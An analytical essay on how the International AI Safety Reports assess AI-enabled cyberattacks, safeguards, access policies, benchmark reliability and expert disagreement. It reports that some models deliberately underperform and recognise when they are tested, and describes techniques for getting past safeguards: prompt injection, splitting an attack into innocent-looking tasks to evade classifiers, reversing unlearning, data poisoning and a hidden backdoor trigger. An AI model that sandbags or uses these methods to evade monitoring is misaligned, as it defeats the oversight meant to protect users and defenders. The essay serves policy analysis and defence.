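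In this example, at least one flaw remains 63% of the time, and an attacker gets through all ten steps 35% of the time. If the attacker always finds a remaining flaw, the whole attack succeeds about 22% of the time (63% of 35%).

AI could raise or lower an attacker's chance of getting through all ten steps undetected. If AI monitoring raises the chance of detection from 10% to 20% per step, the attacker's chance of success falls from 35% to 11%. If AI instead helps the attacker look like an ordinary user and halves the chance of detection to 5% per step, the chance of success rises to 60%. AI also makes it easier to attack many targets. Even with the better monitoring, an attacker who doesn't care which clinic he gets into and tries ten similar ones has about a 68% chance of getting into at least one.

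The chance that no flaw remains is even more sensitive. If a defender with 100 flaws uses AI to fix 99.9% of them instead of 99%, that chance rises from 37% to about 90%. If careless use of coding assistants doubles the number of flaws to 200, the chance at the 99% fix rate falls from 37% to 13%.

But a defender doesn't have to fix every flaw, because a flaw that no attacker finds does no damage. The table shows the chance that attackers find none of the flaws the defender missed, again starting from 100.

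| | Attackers find 10% of the remaining flaws | Attackers find 50% of the remaining flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Defender fixes 99% | 90% | 61% |
| Defender fixes 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If only the attackers get better tools, the defender's chance of staying safe falls from 90% to 61%. If both sides get them, it rises to 95%. These figures depend on how much I assumed each side's tools improve, but they show why the International AI Safety Report raised unequal access as a concern in January 2025.

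Which side gets a model first may matter as much as how good the model is. If defenders search with the same model first, they will have fixed many of the flaws it can find by the time attackers start looking.

### Choices about access, funding and standards

The 2026 Report still called the balance uncertain, but said it depends in part on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. For example, attackers don't need certified tools, but defenders in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, find AI security tools hard to adopt because there is no standard way to check their quality.

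Funding could help by reducing the number of flaws. Researchers have suggested that AI could rewrite large amounts of old code to make it more secure. In the example above, a defender who fixes 99% of flaws would benefit about as much from cutting their number from 100 to ten as from fixing 99.9% of the original 100.

Defenders who adopt AI also give attackers a new target. The 2026 Report describes prompt injection, in which attackers manipulate an AI system through malicious inputs, and the poisoning of data a system relies on. The Second Key Update cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data made it produce unwanted outputs in response to particular prompts. If a hospital relies on an AI system to detect intruders, an attacker who corrupts that system may be able to get in unnoticed.

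The report is not allowed to make recommendations, but it can say that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices without telling governments and companies what to choose. This claim is harder to test than the 2025 conditions. Evidence can show whether one of those conditions holds, but almost any outcome is compatible with the claim about choices.

### Refusals, classifiers and bans

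Developers can try to stop attackers from using their models by adding safeguards at several points. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues call this combination *defence-in-depth*. If one safeguard fails, another may still stop the attacker.

Developers can leave harmful material out of a model's training data. According to the Update, this seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones. Leaving out hacking material would also make the model worse at programming. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, partly by inventing attacks on the model and training it to resist them. Once the model is in use, separate programs called classifiers check for signs of misuse, such as requests to write malware, and companies close the accounts of people they identify as attackers.

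Each layer of protection sometimes fails. The Update reports that skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, although the rate had been falling. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. An attacker would then have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, but only about a 19% chance if the company closed their account after three. Closing accounts can therefore make refusals much more effective, provided that the company notices quickly and the attacker can't open another account.

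The figure of one half is only a rough guide to how often criminals can get a model to help with hacking. It comes from developers' reports on prompt injection, which often means hiding instructions in something that a model reads for an innocent user. Asking a model to write malware is different, and may succeed more or less often.

An attacker may not need to trick the safeguards if every request looks innocent. The group behind the intrusion that Anthropic reported in November 2025 claimed to be testing a client's defences and split the attack into small jobs. A classifier that judges one message at a time has little evidence of such an attack. The layers of safeguards are also not fully independent. The Update cites research showing that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can defeat several at once.

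Companies use safety frameworks to set out when they will add such protections. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, and over half of the frameworks had appeared that year. They cover cyber capabilities among other risks, and the responses they list range from restricting access to pausing development. Many of the measures are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This matters for hacking because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks.

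### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, so researchers and small firms can study the model and run it cheaply on their own machines. But the developer can't take the weights back, and the 2026 Report points out that monitoring and account bans don't work against attackers who run the model offline.

Developers have tried to build protection into the weights. One method, *unlearning*, aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model in a way that is hard to undo. The Second Key Update reports that researchers have reversed it with further training on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the original training data appears to last better, but for hacking it has the same problem with programming skill. The Update judges the protections for open-weight models to be immature overall.

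Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that the gap was shrinking. The Update doesn't measure hacking ability separately, but if the same gap applies there, a company that restricts access to a powerful model delays attackers by months. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix flaws, but ten months is too short for a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system.

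### The same request from three people

The hardest problem for safeguards is that attackers and defenders ask models for the same things. Suppose someone gives a model the code of the clinic's booking package and asks it to find a flaw in the upload page and write a file that proves the flaw is real. The package's maker, a tester hired by the clinic and a thief could all send this request in the same words. The maker needs the file to confirm that the flaw exists and, later, that the patch works.

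Even an accurate classifier would block many honest people. If one in 1,000 security requests were malicious, and a classifier caught 95% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the others, then out of 100,000 requests it would stop 95 malicious ones and 1,998 honest ones. That is about 21 honest requests blocked for each malicious one. The real proportions are unknown, but when attackers are a small minority of users, even a classifier with a low error rate can block defenders more often than it stops attackers. A single attacker can do far more damage than a blocked tester suffers, so the classifier may still be worth using.

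The 2025 Report raised this concern mainly about research. It warned that limits on offensive research could weaken a country's security if other countries didn't impose them too. The 2026 Report also raises it about products, warning that models that refuse security questions can hamper defenders.

The 2025 Report's key findings included the judgement that, in principle, the risk "appears at least partially manageable". The phrase is in neither the First Key Update's passage on cyberattacks nor the 2026 Report's section. The Second Key Update, which is about managing risks, concludes that the overall effectiveness of current measures is uncertain. The 2026 key findings pair the available safeguards with the dual-use dilemma and make no overall judgement. The later publications do not call the risk unmanageable, and the phrase may have been dropped simply because "partially" told readers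 too little. But dropping it was reasonable, because the evidence gathered between the two Reports was mostly about how people get around safeguards.

### Vetted access in 2026

If a company can't tell from the text of a request whether it comes from a security tester or an attacker, it can check who sent it. The 2026 Report covers this idea in one sentence, which cites Anthropic and says that some developers had begun to limit certain products to vetted organisations. Vetting became much more important in the months after the Report came out.

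*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, May 2025) proposed "differential access", which means giving defenders better access to AI's hacking abilities than attackers have. According to the summary by IAPS, the research institute that published the proposal, developers should promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, but control the distribution of medium-risk ones and give certain defenders priority.

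Ten days after the 2026 Report came out, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report on applying safety frameworks to a specific risk. The guidance requires companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when they decide how to treat a model. It also describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's members on the levels of cyber capability that should trigger protections. The members are AI companies, so these thresholds would apply to them.

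Anthropic and OpenAI then took different approaches. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with a small group of partners that included 12 major technology firms, among them Amazon's cloud business AWS, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is open to vetted companies and independent security professionals, in tiers that give some users more capable and more permissive models. In a plan published in April 2026, OpenAI argued against limiting such models to a few approved organisations. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that the company planned to extend the programme to federal, state and local government and to smaller providers of critical infrastructure.

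A small group is easier to vet and monitor, and its members' products are so common that fixing them protects many other people. The clinic would be safer if Microsoft fixed flaws in Windows before criminals found them, even if nobody at the clinic had heard of Glasswing. But the small firm that makes the clinic's booking software isn't on the list, and none of the partners would notice that an administrator had left a password in a settings file. A wider programme could reach the small firm, but each additional user might misuse the model or lose control of an account.

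IAPS found that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved in the companies' programmes, and noted that the companies choose participants without the classified intelligence that a government has about threats. An article in Lawfare by people who helped to coin the term "differential access" criticised both companies for offering no concrete strategy to turn access into better defences at the organisations that need them most. The trailing-edge problem applies here too. A hospital with one overworked technician doesn't become safer just by giving her access to a powerful model, since someone still has to run it, check what it finds and install the repairs.

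Others disagree about whether developers should restrict access at all. Restrictions meant to keep a model from criminals also keep it from any defender who hasn't passed the access check. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limits can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else, and that open-weight models help both sides. She has a commercial interest in access because security companies depend on these models, but her concern about unequal access also appears in the 2025 Report.

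The software industry association BSA (2026) accepts early access but wants a structured and predictable process, so that trusted defenders can find and patch critical flaws before a model's general release. Its member companies would probably be among the first to benefit. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls on the US government to decide who gets full-strength tools, and proposes verified, logged and auditable access for federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors, with a fast way to add users during a major incident. Logs would help investigators if an approved user turned out to be an attacker or had their password stolen, but would not help once a comparable model was available to download.

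## How far the evidence can carry the conclusions

Developers test a model before deciding who may use it, and the Report relies on many of the same tests. A score that overstates a model's ability may lead developers to withhold a fairly weak model from defenders, while one that understates it may let a dangerous model go on general sale. Both full editions warn of errors in both directions, but neither estimates their size.

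### Scores that are too high

A model may already have seen the answers to a cyber benchmark's tasks. According to the 2025 Report, these benchmarks often take their tasks from platforms such as GitHub, which also supply training data, and people publish solutions to old tasks on blogs. If a model can solve 30 of 100 tasks itself but has also memorised the solutions to 20 picked at random, it will score about 44, because it could have solved about six of those 20 without memorising them.

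Memorised answers can also distort a trend. The 2026 Report charts progress using Cybench, a professional-level capture-the-flag benchmark released in August 2024. A model from early 2024 can't have trained on the published benchmark, though its training data may have included material about the competitions that supplied the tasks. By late 2025, a model's training data could have included the tasks, the solutions and articles about both, so part of the rise in scores may come from familiarity with the test. The 2026 Report doesn't estimate the size of this effect for any of its four benchmarks, and its source for the problem is a 2024 paper on language models in general. Testers can check for the effect by comparing a model's results on tasks published before and after its training ended.

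Test organisers also help models by supplying source code, which the 2026 Report gives as a reason for caution. In its test on the web server Nginx, the Turing Institute gave the model the source code, which anyone can download, and told it which files contained the flaw. The second kind of help was less realistic. For open-source software, telling models where to look probably inflates scores more than giving them the code, but the Report mentions only the code.

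The writers also warn that most evaluations test isolated skills. One of the five sources they cite for this is a 2019 paper, written before large language models could attempt such exercises, so the exercises have this weakness even when they aren't used to test AI.

One of the four lines in the report's chart of cybersecurity benchmarks shows scores on CyberSOCEval, which, according to the caption, measures how well a model analyses the behaviour of malware from logs. Defenders do this work after they catch a suspicious program. An attacker might use the skill to study somebody else's malware, but a rising score is weak evidence that a model can break into anything. The chart's title is accurate, but a reader who takes all four lines as measures of attacking ability will overestimate the evidence for that ability.

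### Scores that are too low

Most tests count an attempt as either a success or a failure, which hides the near misses that the 2025 Report warned about. GPT-4o's GET request in the Nginx test was one. Somebody who had read the faulty function could have changed "GET" to "TRACE", but the test recorded a failure, just as it would have if the model had written nonsense.

If a model solves 20 of 100 tasks alone and comes close on another 30, and a person can finish 20 of those 30, the two together solve 40. The published score for the model alone would be half of what an attacker could achieve with it. Neither Report says how common near misses are.

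#### Elicitation and the XBOW case

A model's score also depends on *elicitation*, or drawing out its full ability with tools, instructions and supporting software (scaffolding). With scaffolding, a model can send a request to a server, read the reply, keep notes and start again, while a model that can only write text has to guess the reply.

The 2026 Report cites a 2025 post by XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, for the claim that outsiders had "reportedly" used scaffolding to reveal more cyber ability than pre-release tests had measured. The post is entitled *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*.

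A doubled score can mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. The gain shows that a developer's tests missed something only if XBOW and the developer tested similar tasks. XBOW sells scaffolding, so it has a commercial reason to say that scaffolding matters. But Palisade Research, a non-profit whose work the Report also cites for this claim, found a similar effect on InterCode-CTF, where better supporting software more than doubled GPT-4o's score. The two cases make it hard to treat a developer's score as the most a model can do.

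Poor elicitation matters most when a company uses a score to decide on protections. Suppose it restricts any model that solves at least half of a set of hard tasks. Its testers get 30%, so it releases the model without restrictions, and a month later a customer with better software gets 60%. The UK AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025, which may make results easier to compare, but no protocol can include tools invented after the release.

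A model might also underperform on purpose. The First Key Update describes research in which models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, and a few demonstrations in which they underperformed. That evidence comes mostly from laboratories, and the Update discusses it in a passage on controlling AI, not in the one on cyberattacks. The 2026 cyber section doesn't list deliberate underperformance among the reasons scores may be too low. If it happened in a hacking test, better scaffolding would not necessarily fix it.

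#### Tests without people

The 2026 Report describes collaboration between people and AI as the dominant way of working in cyber operations, but most of its test results come from models working alone. No benchmark on its chart measures the capabilities of a group like the one behind the intrusion that Anthropic reported.

The same Report's section on biological weapons discusses a suitable method, the *uplift study*. Researchers give some people access to a model and others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups perform a task. The cyber section cites no such study of attackers. This is odd, because hacking should be easier to study this way. The biological section explains that researchers studying biological weapons risk breaking national security laws or treaties, so they often use harmless substitute tasks. But volunteers can legally attack a private network built for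 the purpose.

Such a study would still be expensive. If 30% of people succeeded without a model and 50% with one, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Both groups would also need realistic skills, because a result for students would be weak evidence about a professional criminal group.

### The gaps in the two editions

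Each full edition lists perceived gaps in the evidence on cyberattacks. The lists overlap less than one would expect from editions a year apart.

| Subject | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attacks | More studies needed | Most tests still cover isolated skills | Partly filled |
| Trends in ability | Better tracking needed | Charts four benchmarks | Partly filled |
| Human baselines | Lacking | Not listed | Partly filled |
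| Industrial test sites | Suggested | Not listed | Dropped |
| People working with AI | A gap of its own | Mentioned only as a reason for low scores | Still open |
| Elicitation | A difficulty for policymakers | Listed | Still open |
| Effect on real attacks | Not listed | Listed | New |

Researchers had started to test models on whole attacks, using networks with several machines, and Google DeepMind researchers had published a framework for evaluating models at each stage of an attack. The 2026 Report uses both. Capture-the-flag rankings and records of how long human players took provided some human baselines, though mostly for puzzles.

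The 2025 Report called for tests in copies of physical infrastructure because an attack on a power station can do damage that an attack on a website can't. The 2026 Report's list omits such tests, although nobody had clearly solved the problem. The closest result from 2025 was probably the AI agent CAI's sixth place in the Dragos contest on industrial control systems, but collecting flags in a contest is still very different from attacking a working substation.

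The Report also seems to have dropped collaboration between people and AI from its list of gaps before anyone filled that gap. The 2026 Report describes how people and AI divide the work by citing Cybench, a benchmark for models, and a paper on people and AI producing threat intelligence, which is defensive work. Neither measures how much a model helps an attacker.

The International AI Safety Report could add AI's effect on real attacks only once attackers' use of AI was further along. According to the January 2025 edition, attackers were just beginning to use AI, so there was little reason to ask how that use had affected the number of attacks.

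### Counting the asterisks

In the Report, an asterisk on a reference means that an AI company published the source or that at least half of a preprint's authors work for a for-profit AI company. The table below follows this marking and counts each numbered source once per cyber passage, including sources cited in captions, tables and boxes.

| Passage | Sources | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
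| 2025 Report | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| First Key Update | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 2026 Report | 92 | 32 | 35% |

The 2026 figure counts two versions of the Turing Institute's paper as separate sources. Counting them as one leaves the share at 35%. The difference between 31% and 35% is too small to show that the writers relied more on companies in 2026, since one more starred source in the 2025 passage would have raised its share to 33%.

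The low share in the First Key Update is partly a marking error. The Update cites a post by the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities and a Google post about AI for defenders, both without asterisks. The 2026 Report marks the same two posts with asterisks. Adding the missing asterisks raises the Update's share to 25%.

The 2026 report also puts asterisks on six security companies, including CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Dragos, which mainly sell protection. Without those six, the share would be 28%. A security company gains customers if attacks look frightening, whereas an AI company may want its model to look powerful to investors and safe to regulators.

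The share of starred sources varies by claim. The 2026 Report's table of attack trends cites 14 sources, of which 11 are starred, including all eight in the two rows on technical attacks, which cover stolen data and the weaponisation of flaws. Only one of the four sources for the statement that AI systems fail at long attacks is starred. The Report therefore relies mainly on companies for its account of what criminals do and on academics for its account of what models fail to do.

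Counting each source once also understates how much the report uses some of them. It cites Anthropic's August 2025 threat report six times and Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* five times. At the other extreme, the 2025 count includes a user guide to Amazon's logging service, cited to show that developers already build AI into auditing tools.

An asterisk means that a source may have a commercial interest, not that its facts are wrong. The post in which Anthropic admitted its model's failure at PlaidCTF has one too. Readers can also check some company claims elsewhere. For one flaw that Google found in SQLite, the 2026 Report cites both Google's post and an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The entry confirms that the flaw exists, but not how much of the search the AI did.

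A claim can also be wrong, or impossible for outsiders to check, when its source has no asterisk. The Report wrongly credits a single system with the 77% figure from DARPA's announcement, which has no asterisk. This was a misreading of the announcement, which a label would not have prevented. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has no asterisk either, but its forecasts rest on classified evidence that outsiders can't examine.

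### Why threat reports cannot settle the cause

The number of attacks in a threat report is the number that happened, multiplied by the share that somebody noticed and the share of those that reached the people counting. If attacks rise by 20%, and the shares noticed and reported each rise by 25%, the count rises by 87.5%.

The 2026 Report quotes Microsoft's finding that destructive attacks, including ransomware, rose by about 87%. Different combinations of changes in the number of attacks, the share noticed and the share of those reported could produce that figure. For example, attacks could have fallen by 10% while the shares noticed and reported each rose by about 44%. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell which combination is closest, and Microsoft may not know either, because it can't count the attacks it missed.

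A rise in recorded attacks alongside progress in AI is weak evidence that AI is helping attackers. Defenders use AI to detect intrusions, so better models could raise the number of recorded attacks without helping attackers. New reporting laws, larger ransom payments, or a split in a large criminal group could also raise the number over the same period.

AI companies can read what customers asked their models to do but usually don't know whether an attack worked, while security companies can study the damage on a victim's machine but have to guess who or what wrote the code. For example, the 2026 Report quotes CrowdStrike calling one destructive script "likely" the work of a language model. Even when Microsoft and OpenAI combined both kinds of record in February 2024, they could show only that state-linked groups had used AI, not what the groups would have achieved without it.

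Researchers could get closer to the cause of a rise in recorded attacks by comparing types of attack within one company's data. If attacks that AI makes easier rose by 40% while others rose by 30%, better detection would be less likely to explain the difference, provided it had improved equally for both. But criminals who switched to the attacks AI makes easier would widen the gap without committing more crimes. Researchers would also have to agree on which attacks AI makes easier, and that list changes with each new model.

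The 2026 Report acknowledges that incident reports and threat intelligence "rarely allow for confident attribution". Its "very likely" grade for phishing is compatible with this only because the grade covers any contribution by AI, however small. A minister probably wants to know whether phishing would have risen noticeably less without AI, and the evidence in the Report's table doesn't answer that.

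### The delay before publication

Even a sound result reaches readers late. Researchers choose a model, test it and write up the results, and the Report's writers then have to find the paper and get their text through review. By the time a government acts on the edition, developers may have replaced the tested model twice.

The 2025 Report was published 55 days after writing ended. OpenAI's safety document for the full version of o1 is dated the day writing ended, so the Report's figures for finding flaws come from the September preview of o1. Bengio's note on o3 covered one later development but included no results from hacking tests.

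The latest attack that the 2026 cyber section describes is the intrusion that Anthropic reported in November 2025, about two and a half months before the Report came out. Of the 86 sources that the Report first cites in that section, 64 date from 2025. But a paper from late 2025 may describe a model from early that year, so a source's date is a poor guide to the age of the ability it measured.

The 2025 Report includes a Cybench score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. By the time the next edition appeared in February 2026, that model was about 20 months old. Over 20 months, the length of programming tasks that the best systems can handle would grow about sixfold at the threefold yearly rate the 2026 Report describes, and about 27-fold at the UK institute's later estimate of a doubling every 4.2 months. Neither rate applies directly to hacking, but even the lower one is large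 enough to matter when interpreting the older score.

The Key Updates shorten the wait for the next assessment, but they don't speed up the underlying research. The Second Key Update says the lack of evidence on how well safeguards work in practice is partly due to how quickly developers build and release models. Testing a safeguard takes time, and the developer may change the model or the safeguard before the testers finish.

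The delay weakens some conclusions more than others. If an AI system has found a real flaw in SQLite, that remains true whatever later systems do. A finding that systems cannot do something applies only to the models tested and the software used to test them, and a new model or better scaffolding can overturn it in a day. Low scores therefore go out of date faster than anything else in a yearly edition, and poor elicitation may have made them too low even when they were new. The 2026 Report's chart dates its scores, so readers can judge their age. The Report qualifies its key finding, that AI cannot carry out attacks autonomously, with "yet", but doesn't name the models or months the finding covers.

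## Where the experts disagreed

The gaps in the evidence leave experts room to reach different conclusions. Bengio's Interim Report and the 2025 Report both state that their contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but neither lists the questions. No edition includes a vote or a signed position on cyberattacks. The public record of disagreement consists of one named objection, a few references to "some experts", and the wording of the passages themselves.

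### The only named dissent

The Interim Report has a page headed "Differing views", where the UK government's 2024 rules allowed Panel members to record objections. Both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, and neither concerns cyberattacks.

Seoighe found the general tone of the report "excessively negative". He argued that readers might conclude the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which might reduce the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and to cover human rights assessments, which he considered a significant omission. His complaint about tone could extend to the cyber passage, but that passage was one of the calmer ones. The 2026 report left broader concerns such as human rights largely to other bodies, including the UN's scientific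 panel.

The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 Reports list no "Differing views" section. Perhaps nobody still objected, or those who did chose not to do so publicly. The 2024 rules formally covered only the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, but a UK government notice updated in July 2025, while the next edition was in preparation, still described the option of recording differing views. Members therefore probably had that option in 2026 too.

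### Uncertainty and disagreement

Experts can all be unsure of an answer without disagreeing about it. On other subjects, the International AI Safety Report recorded both agreement and disagreement, as the 2024 rules called for. In its section on losing control of AI, the Interim Report described some experts who found such scenarios implausible, others who found them likely, and others who thought them improbable but serious enough to consider. It also reported broad agreement that the systems of the time posed no significant risk of this kind.

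The cyber passages describe much less disagreement. The 2025 Report says "some experts are concerned" that AI could automate the search for flaws, improve attack strategies and help attackers evade detection. It cites two sources and describes no opposing view, so readers can't tell whether the other experts were unconcerned or hadn't written about it.

The table lists four questions that the 2026 Report leaves open.

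| Question | Position in the 2026 Report | Opposing camps described? |
|---|---|---|
| Do attackers or defenders gain more? | Uncertain, and partly a matter of choices | No |
| Does AI increase the harm, or mainly the speed? | Overall scale and severity uncertain | No |
| Do test results carry over to real operations? | Only "limited insight" | No |
| Can security measures prevent secret tampering with AI systems? | Feasibility of tampering not established | Yes |

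The disagreement on the first question is easier to find in the works the writers cite, such as those by Lohn and by Murphy and Stone.

Bengio and colleagues also cite the same company source for two warnings, that access to source code makes test scores look too high and that ignoring near misses makes them look too low. Both can be true of the same test, so they are better evidence of a measurement problem than of disagreement among experts.

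### Why people who agree about the models may still disagree

The Interim Report's summary lists AI-enabled hacking among possible future risks whose likelihood researchers debate. It says their views often differ because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work, and how fast AI will improve.

Suppose two experts agree that AI will double the number of attempted break-ins at hospitals from 10,000 to 20,000 a year, and that 2% succeed today. One expects better defences to halve the success rate, which would keep the total at 200 successful break-ins. The other expects hospitals to change nothing, which would raise it to 400. They could interpret every benchmark the same way and still disagree about whether AI makes hospitals less safe. Data on how quickly hospitals improve their defences might settle their argument, but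 better tests of models would not.

### New attackers or faster ones?

Whether AI does more than speed up attacks depends largely on who benefits from it. If it only saves time for people who could already break into computers, the number of skilled attackers still limits the damage, but that limit weakens if AI lets unskilled people break in too.

The Interim Report is inconsistent in how strongly it words this point. Its summary describes AI-enabled hacking as a risk that "could emerge", and the key information at the top of the cyber passage says AI "could uplift the cyber expertise of individuals". A few paragraphs later, the report says without qualification that AI systems "reduce the cost, technical know-how, and expertise needed" for attacks. Someone quoting the report could therefore make the claim sound either speculative or established.

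The 2025 Report took a middle position. It said that AI lowered the barrier to more sophisticated attacks, but that quick access to public information did not automatically make anyone an expert. Experts still had to put a good deal of their own knowledge into AI systems to make them effective at exploiting flaws, and the Report said this had not changed since May 2024. One of the two sources for that last claim was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose entrants were specialist teams.

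That evidence shows that experts had to build the tools, but not that only experts could use them. The 2026 Report's remarks on ready-made AI tools, and on thieves who would probably not have attacked without AI, suggest that newcomers benefit too. But the report also says it is unclear whether AI has let attackers do things beyond their own level of skill.

These statements are compatible if AI mostly helps new attackers carry out simple attacks. More people would then fall victim to familiar kinds of attack, while the most advanced attacks would stay about as advanced as before. I think this is the most plausible reading of the evidence up to early 2026, though the sources give no figures for new attackers or their victims.

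### Secret tampering with AI systems

The only dispute presented as a disagreement between experts is in a box on attacks against AI systems themselves. The box uses *tampering* to mean interfering with the development of an AI system to change how it behaves later. Tampering can produce a *backdoor*, a trigger that makes a model behave in a particular way under certain conditions, or a hidden objective, which steers the model's behaviour without its users' knowledge. These backdoors are different from the hardware backdoors in chips that the 2025 Report discussed.

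Suppose a company sells the clinic an AI system that watches its network for intruders. Someone who helped build it has secretly trained it to ignore any activity that contains a certain three-word phrase. The system catches every intruder in the company's tests because none of them used the phrase. Testers could not realistically find the phrase by guessing. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years.

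In the box, researchers who worry about tampering argue that more capable systems could carry out more sophisticated hidden behaviour, that the people responsible could make it hard to detect, and that an individual or small group could gain covert influence over a very capable model that many others depend on. Other researchers believe that security measures will be enough to protect AI systems, but the writers don't explain why or name the measures.

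The two views are also unevenly sourced. The Safety Report cites two works for the claim that tampering will become more sophisticated and harder to detect, but only one for the reassuring view, and that work is also one of the two cited for the worry. It may describe both opinions, but readers still have little evidence for assessing the reassuring one.

The experts seem to disagree about what security measures would have to achieve. Controlling who can change a model during training might stop a dishonest employee, but it would do less against someone who plants material on public websites and waits for a developer to collect it. The Second Key Update reports that about 250 malicious documents can make a model produce unwanted outputs. This suggests that such an attack is possible, although an unwanted output is much simpler than a hidden objective. If prevention fails, developers have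 to detect the problem in the finished model. The 2026 report says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes detection harder.

The skeptics also have good reasons. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but they were working on their own models and had no security staff to evade. The International AI Safety Report concludes that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. I find the worried side's case stronger on the difficulty of detecting tampering. Its case that attackers would have the opportunity is unproven, since they would first have to reach the training process or the data.

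### How drafting affects the wording

Subject experts outside the team reviewed early drafts of the 2026 edition before a consolidated draft went to the Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". The list of contributors describes the Panel's role as "technical feedback only", a phrase that does not appear in the lists in the two earlier editions.

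The editions include neither drafts nor comments, so readers can't see disagreements that the writers settled before publication. A reviewer who thinks AI favours attackers and one who thinks it favours defenders could both accept a sentence stating that the balance depends in part on choices about access, funding and standards. The 2026 Report contains almost exactly that sentence, but its vagueness isn't proof of a compromise, because the writers may equally have reached it by reading the literature.

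Review did not always make the wording more cautious. The 2026 key finding on autonomous attacks omits the word "reliably", which makes it firmer than the passage it summarises. The reviewers, who included Google and Microsoft, also let through the mistaken claim that a single system found 77% of the planted flaws, perhaps because they were reading for balance and not checking numbers.

The choice of writers also matters. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute belonged to the Writing Group for all three editions. He also co-authored the Nginx test that supplies scores for the cyber charts in both full editions. The contributor lists don't show who drafted which section. Specialists who have published nothing on the subject are hard to find, but the Report's asterisks mark only company sources, so readers can't tell from them when a writer's own research is cited. Bengio excluded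 companies from the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited their evidence for the next edition.

The cyber sections of the 2025 and 2026 Reports name no country as an attacker, although they use disclosures in which Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic linked hacking groups to particular states, among them China. They refer instead to "state-sponsored" groups, "nation-states" and "a threat actor". China has a nominee on the Panel, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked for the names to be left out. The writers had a good reason of their own to omit them, because attribution is the part of a company's account that outsiders can check least, and the sections are about what AI can do.

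Because of the disclaimers, readers can't attribute any claim in the Report to a particular expert or government, including the claim that AI can't yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. In the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, the text "does not represent" the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the supporting governments. The 2026 Report changes this to "does not necessarily represent". The earlier wording was odd because Bengio, the Chair, had the final say over the text.

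### The United States in 2026

The United States did not back the 2026 Report. Bengio confirmed this when the Report came out in February, and said the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The US is therefore missing from the list of 29 nominating countries, although the UK government's Panel list of July 2025 had included a US nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce.

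The US government gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for comment. The decision fits a wider US retreat from international work on AI safety. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recalls that Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit in February 2025. A month later the US standards agency, NIST, told partner scientists to remove the term "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, the US opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance in a debate at the UN Security Council. In January 2026 it also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

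But a general retreat doesn't fully explain the timing. The US still had a nominee on the Panel months after Vance's speech, and it commented on drafts. It may have objected to something in the final text, or senior officials may have decided late not to support the Report, whatever it contained.

There is no evidence that the cyber findings played any part. The section warns that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security, a point an administration sceptical of AI regulation would probably welcome. American officials might have wanted it to name China, but that is a guess.

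The US could have asked for a note of dissent, as Ireland's nominee did in 2024. Such a note would have shown which findings it disputed, if any. Because it declined to sign instead, the writers had no specific objections to answer. The cyber section still relies heavily on evidence from American companies.
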